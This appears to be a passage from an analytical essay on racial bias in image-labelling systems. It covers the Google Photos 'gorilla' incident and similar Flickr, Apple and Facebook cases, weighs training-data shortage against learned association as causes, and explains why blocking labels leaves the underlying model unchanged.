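The app is fair if fairness means equal error rates. But its warnings are right nearly half the time for light-skinned users and only one time in seven for dark-skinned users. To make the warnings equally reliable while still catching 80% of cancers, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate for dark-skinned users to 1.8%. Raising the threshold for them could achieve that rate, but the app would then miss more of their cancers. More training pictures might reduce both false positives and missed cancers, but as long as cancer rates differ, an imperfect classifier generally cannot perform equally for both groups on every measure.

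*Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, October 2026) reports that the testing company Fime and its academic partners found that no single measure can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. A system certified on one measure could therefore fail on another.

*Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a July 2026 review, recommends reporting sensitivity (the share of cancers found), false positive and false negative rates, AUC and the accuracy of confidence scores for each Fitzpatrick skin type. To estimate a sensitivity of about 80% to within 5 percentage points, a developer needs roughly 250 pictures of cancer in each group. If only 2% of dark-skinned users' pictures show cancer, the developer would have to collect more than 12,000 of their pictures or seek out confirmed cases from clinics.

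## Reported failures in photo apps

None of these audits measured the tags that photo apps put on their users' pictures. The public knows about those tags mainly from people who found offensive ones and posted them online, and from journalists who then tested the apps.

### The "gorillas" folder in Google Photos

Google released Photos as a stand-alone app in May 2015. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a 22-year-old software developer in Brooklyn, noticed that it had begun sorting pictures by what they showed. According to WNYC's *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla* (2015), the app had correctly labelled his brother's graduation but had labelled a series of concert pictures "gorilla". *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021) reports that the app gave this label to more than 80 pictures, all of a Black friend whom Alciné had photographed in Prospect Park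 nearly a year earlier. Other reports say that Alciné was in the pictures too.

In 2015, Alciné posted a screenshot on Twitter showing that Google's Photos app had tagged black people as gorillas. According to *Google dev apologizes after Photos app tags black people as gorillas* (2015), Yonatan Zunger, the chief architect of Google+, replied within an hour and a half and promised a fix that evening. The first fix did not work, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database, so Google stopped applying the tag "gorilla" to any picture. A spokeswoman said the company was "appalled and genuinely sorry".

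Zunger also said that the app had once had a bug that tagged people of all races as dogs, and that Google's software had handled differences in skin tone and lighting poorly. He promised longer-term work on "words to be careful about in photos of people" and on recognising dark-skinned faces, according to the BBC's *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. He said the team also still had work to do on pictures in which the app found no human face.

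That last remark may explain why the first fix failed. If Google had set the app to withhold animal labels wherever it detected a face, the fix would not have worked on photos where the detector missed the face. A detector that works poorly on dark skin would miss Black people's faces most often. This is a guess, since Zunger's published remarks do not describe the first fix.

Two publications later tested what Google had done about the label. WIRED searched a collection of 40,000 images that included many animals (*When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind*, 2018). The New York Times used 44 images of people, animals and objects (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas*, 2023).

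| Search word | Google Photos, 2018 | Google Photos, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

In 2018, Google confirmed to WIRED that it had blocked the term "gorilla" after the incident and was also blocking "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Searches found capuchin and colobus monkeys only if they left out the word "monkey". By 2023 the block seems to have extended to baboons and orangutans. A few missed animals in a test of 44 images could be ordinary errors, but a Google spokesman, Michael Marconi, told The New York Times that the company had stopped Photos from labelling anything as a monkey or ape. He said the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

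The newspaper also tried three competitors. Apple Photos recognised most animals but not most primates, and a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the written word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Microsoft's OneDrive found no animals. Amazon Photos returned gorillas along with other primates, and its results for other animals were similarly broad.

The blog post *Suggested Searches in Apple Photos* (2019) reported that a search for "gorilla" found nothing in a library that contained gorillas. A month later, a user wrote in *Can't find monkeys in photos on my device* (2019) that "monkey" found nothing either, although "animals" brought up the monkeys. The software had evidently recognized that the pictures showed animals but lacked the search term "monkey". Apple declined to comment to The New York Times. It may have blocked the labels, or it may have left them off its list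 from the start under its rule against offensive classes.

### Too few pictures or a learned association

Two former Google employees who had worked on the technology told The New York Times that the system confused Black people with gorillas because its training set had too few photos of Black people. They also said that Google had asked too few employees to test the feature before its release.

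The first claim is about why the model made the error, and the second is about why nobody at Google noticed it. If the error appeared in one of every 200 photo libraries belonging to dark-skinned users, 20 dark-skinned testers would have about a 10% chance of finding it, and Google would need about 600 for a 95% chance. A modest round of testing among a mostly white staff could easily miss such an error.

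The claim about the training set is the best direct evidence on the cause, because people who worked on the system were in a position to know what went into it. But the two employees are anonymous, they spoke eight years later, and the article gives no count of the pictures. Google's training set is private, so outsiders don't know what share of it showed Black people, or how many pictures that was. The absolute number probably matters more than the share for errors of this type.

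The rival explanation is that the model had learned a racist association. The table of predictions in the theory section gives some ways to compare the two explanations, though most need data that only Google has. The folder of more than 80 pictures with the same wrong label is only weak evidence of a learned association. A shortage of examples should produce more scattered errors, but these pictures show one person at one concert, presumably in the same clothes and similar light. A network tends to label near-identical pictures alike whatever the cause of its mistake, so the folder is closer to one error than to 80. It also contains only pictures that received this label, so it can't show what other wrong labels the app gave to Black people.

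Alciné tweeted that the app mislabelled "only photos I have with her", which also counts against a strong general link between dark skin and "gorilla". He is Black and presumably had other pictures of himself and his family in the app. A link strong enough to outweigh everything else in a picture should have affected those too. It seems more likely that the network had low confidence in classifying dark-skinned people in general, and that something about the concert pictures, perhaps the light, led to the wrong label.

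Confidence scores would help distinguish the two causes, because a shortage of training images usually goes with low confidence and a learned association with high confidence. Google has not published the scores or the app's threshold, so the folder shows only that the scores passed that threshold. Marconi said that Google had since improved its technology, partly by "diversifying our image datasets". More varied images should help with both causes, so a resulting fall in errors would not show which one was responsible.

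"Racist association" can also mean two things. A model could learn the old racist comparison itself, but only if its training data contained pictures of Black people labelled as apes, or web text that used the slur. Data gathered from the internet could contain either, but none of these reports presents evidence that it did. A model could also learn to treat dark colouring as strong evidence for an animal because so few of the pictures labelled "person" have it, as calculated in the theory section. In that case the former employees are right about the shortage, and the network has still learned to link a colour with a label. This combination fits the known facts best, though there are few of them.

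None of these reports connects Google Photos with ImageNet. The New York Times reports that Google collected a large number of images for the app, but doesn't say where they came from. ImageNet has a gorilla category, and Google's engineers could have used ImageNet for pretraining, but without evidence that they did, the audits of ImageNet can't explain this error.

Learned associations are much easier to identify when someone has seen the training data, as happened at Clarifai, a company that sells image-recognition software. In 2017 Deborah Raji, who later co-wrote several of the audits of commercial services, was working there while the company built a pornography filter. Metz reports that Clarifai trained the filter on images from pornography sites and harmless stock photos. Most of the people in the stock photos were white, which was not true of the pornographic images, and the system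 was learning to classify images of Black people as pornographic.

Metz gives no figures for these two sets, but hypothetical ones show the mechanism. If the sets are the same size, and Black people appear in 30% of the pornographic pictures and 5% of the harmless ones, a training picture that includes a Black person has an 86% chance of being pornographic. Clarifai needed more Black people in the harmless set, because adding more from the same pornography sites would have raised that percentage. Nobody outside Google can say which kind of picture its training set lacked in 2015.

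### Flickr, Facebook and the label "Animal"

Flickr had made a similar error a few weeks before Google did. Its new automatic tags for Corey Deshon's portrait of a Black man named William included "ape" and "animal". Griffin (2015), in *Flickr’s auto-tagging feature goes awry, accidentally tags black people as apes*, notes that the site had given a white woman the same tag. Flickr also labelled the gate of the Dachau concentration camp "jungle gym". The company said that there would be mistakes and that its algorithm learned whenever a user deleted a wrong tag. It did not explain why the network had tagged the portrait "ape".

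The white woman's picture is relevant to the cause. If the network sometimes applies the tag to people of every colour, part of the problem is that it distinguishes people from apes poorly. Finding out whether it makes this mistake more often with Black people would require an audit, because two pictures are too few to compare error rates.

In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril, who had earlier reported the thermometer test, investigated a complaint from a Berlin lawyer who had found pictures depicting Black people under the label "Animal" on his iPhone 8. Kayser-Bril tested one of these pictures against a slightly altered version with lighter skin. Apple's software labelled both versions "People" but only the darker one "Animal". A picture can receive both labels because Apple's network scores each label separately. Google's image-labelling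 service applied "Mammal" to the darker version only. When Kayser-Bril tried other cartoon characters in Google's service, adding a dark overlay to the skin changed the label from a human to an animal in most cases.

This evidence is stronger than a single complaint, because the skin was the main thing that changed and the labels mostly changed in the same direction. But the article does not give the number of characters Kayser-Bril tried, and results from cartoons are weak evidence about photographs. Many cartoon animals stand upright, wear clothes and have human expressions, so the colour of the face may be one of the few clues to whether a drawing shows a person or a bear. A white colleague of Kayser-Bril also reported that Apple had labelled her children "Animal".

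Apple did not answer Kayser-Bril's questions. Tracy Frey, a director for responsible AI at Google, called the result "unacceptable" and said that models learn from real-world data and may amplify its biases. Kayser-Bril lists three possible causes: the training set had too few Black people, annotators used racist tropes, or engineers did not optimise for fairness. He says, correctly, that nobody can tell which of these is responsible without an independent audit. In the article he also describes the labels as a continuation of institutional racism, which is a judgement more about their meaning and history than about how the network produced them.

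The Facebook case is the least informative about image classifiers. In September 2021, Facebook asked people who had watched a *Daily Mail* video of Black men in confrontations with white civilians and police officers whether they wanted to "keep seeing videos about Primates". Darci Groves, a former employee, publicised the prompt. Facebook called it an "unacceptable error", switched off the whole topic-recommendation feature and said it was investigating the cause, according to NPR's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). Mediaite's *Facebook Apologizes for AI Labeling Video of Black Men* quotes the company's only other comment, that its AI is "not perfect". A system that assigns topics to videos can use the sound, title, comments and what else viewers watch, as well as the images. Facebook did not say in these statements which of them produced "Primates",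 so it is unclear whether training images contributed to the error.

All these cases became known because they were shocking, so they are a poor sample of the errors that photo apps make. Google Photos also mistook dogs for horses and clocks for hubcaps in 2015, and labelled a reporter's picture of a bloody elbow "food", according to a news story reproduced in Time.Graphics' *Google Photos Mistakenly Labels Black People ‘Gorillas’* (2015). Those errors would probably not have made the news by themselves, and neither would a white child labelled "animal", which a parent may find funny.

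Public reports can give a very misleading picture of an app's error rates for different groups, because some errors are more likely to be reported than others. Suppose an app gives animal labels to 100 pictures of Black people and 900 of white people, and the error rate is the same for both groups. If one in five of the errors involving Black people is made public, but only one in 500 of those involving white people, there will be 20 public cases involving Black people and about two involving white people. A reader of the news would think the app hardly ever did this to white people. Public reports can also miss a real difference in error rates, since photo libraries are private and many people will delete a hurtful label without telling anyone.

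Nobody outside the companies knows how many pictures the apps labelled correctly, so these reports give no error rates. OpenAI tested CLIP on a known number of images, and CLIP also gave Black faces non-human labels more often than white ones. This makes it unlikely that publicity accounts for the whole pattern, but CLIP is a different model with a different list of labels.

The people who explain these errors also have a stake in the explanation. Frey attributes the errors to the data that exists in the world, while the two former employees attribute them to Google's choices about what to collect and how much to test. Both explanations could be true of the same training set. The employees' account is more specific and less flattering to the project they worked on, which is some reason to believe it.

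### What blocking a label does and does not repair

Blocking the label "gorilla" immediately stops a photo app from applying it to people, however bad its model is. Few people need to search for gorillas, and a single mistake does severe harm. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label, "at least for a while".

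Blocking can be justified even for a very good classifier. Google Photos has more than 1.5 billion monthly users (Shah, 2026, *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*). If they have a billion pictures of dark-skinned people between them, a classifier that mistakes a person for a primate once in a million pictures would still do so 1,000 times. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in a million, Google would have to test about three million such pictures and find no errors. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher at Rice University, suspects that Google's and Apple's software can now tell primates from people, but that the companies don't want to risk their reputations on it.

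What blocking leaves alone is the model. A standard classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so if the app removes label $k$ and rescales the rest, each remaining label $j$ gets

$$p_j'=\frac{p_j}{1-p_k}.$$

Suppose the network gives a photograph of a woman 60% for "gorilla", 25% for "animal" and 15% for "person", and the app blocks "gorilla" and shows only labels above 50%. If the app rescales the remaining scores, "animal" rises to 62.5% and becomes her new tag. If it doesn't rescale them, no label passes the threshold, and a search for "person" will miss her. Either way, the app still fails to recognise her as a person. Something like the first outcome happened on Flickr, where the tag "ape" disappeared from Deshon's portrait but "animal" stayed, according to PetaPixel's *Flickr Fixing ‘Racist’ Auto-Tagging Feature After Black Man Mislabeled ‘Ape’* (2015).

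Google Lens, which identifies what is in a photograph, can recognise an animal without naming it. When The New York Times submitted a picture of a gorilla, Lens offered no name but returned visually similar pictures of other gorillas. The block therefore seems to act only at the last step. The newspaper does not report testing for the original error this way, but an outsider could do so by submitting photographs of many people and counting how often the similar pictures include animals.

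Blocking also makes photos harder for users to find. WIRED uploaded 20 photos of chimpanzees and gorillas to Google Photos and could find some of them by searching for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo", but most of the others were hard to find by any search. Blocking also prevents anyone outside the company from telling whether the underlying problem has gone away. Google says it has improved its data, and it may well have, but a search for "gorilla" would return nothing either way.

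Blocking labels prevents only the errors a company has anticipated, and only in the products where it has thought to block them. Years after the Photos incident, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, a person familiar with the matter told The New York Times. Google fixed the error before customers had the feature. If this account is accurate, testing caught the kind of error in Nest that it had missed in Photos.

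In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), the photographer William Damien describes searching an iPhone for "dog" and getting a portrait of his grandmother, a Black woman from Ghana. Apple could hardly block the word "dog" to prevent such errors, because it is too useful a search term. Damien thinks his editing caused the mistake, because he had made the portrait black and white and deliberately emphasised her dark skin against a white shirt.

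Damien's explanation is plausible, but the picture is unusual in other ways. Anna is lying on a pillow with her eyes closed, a headscarf on and a hand against her head. She was also far older than most people in the training sets researchers have audited. The error affected only one of several pictures of her in the library, so her skin colour alone did not cause it. Damien could test his explanation by searching again with the colour version and with a lighter edit.

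Damien says that Apple Photos has no way to mark a false result, so Anna will appear among the dogs until he deletes the picture. Google Photos and Flickr let users remove a wrong label in 2015. A correction button would stop the app from repeating an offensive result, though it would not prevent the first one. If users could choose to send the picture to Apple, as Damien suggests, the company would also get examples of the kind its training set lacks.

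### Primate searches in 2026

Photo search has changed since the 2023 test. Google Photos now offers Ask Photos, which uses Gemini models to answer questions about a user's pictures. Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* explains how to turn it on. Apple lets users describe the picture they want in ordinary language, such as a named friend skateboarding in a tie-dye shirt. At its June 2026 developer conference, Apple also said it had rebuilt the foundation of search on its devices (Bort, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Search across iOS, iPadOS, and macOS*).

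It is unclear whether either app will now find a gorilla. The latest published test appears to be the one by The New York Times in 2023. Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit text, says that the block is still in place "nearly a decade later", but the newest article it lists is the report of that test. Shah mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block could be the cause, but those users were complaining about poor results in general, and an unreliable search feature would sometimes miss monkeys even without a block.

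There is better evidence that Google Photos still blocks some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user who got no results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" in either Ask Photos or the older search. Searching for "hemp" brought up the pictures. This is one user's report, and the reason for this block is presumably different, but it shows that when one word is blocked, another can still find the same pictures. WIRED found the same problem in 2018, when "capuchin" worked and "capuchin monkey" did not.

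This weakness matters more when users search by description than when an app assigns labels from a fixed list. In 2015 Google could delete the "gorilla" label and be sure that no picture would carry it. A CLIP-type vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, and some picture will be the closest match for "gorilla" even in a library without gorillas. If that picture shows a person, it will appear in the results unless the app sets a minimum score that excludes it or blocks the query. Blocking "gorilla" would not block "silverback" or "big ape" unless somebody had added those terms too. Google and Apple may use a different design, and newer models may make this mistake far less often. Someone with a few hundred photographs of people and primates could check how often it happens in an afternoon, by searching for a range of such words in both apps and counting who appears.
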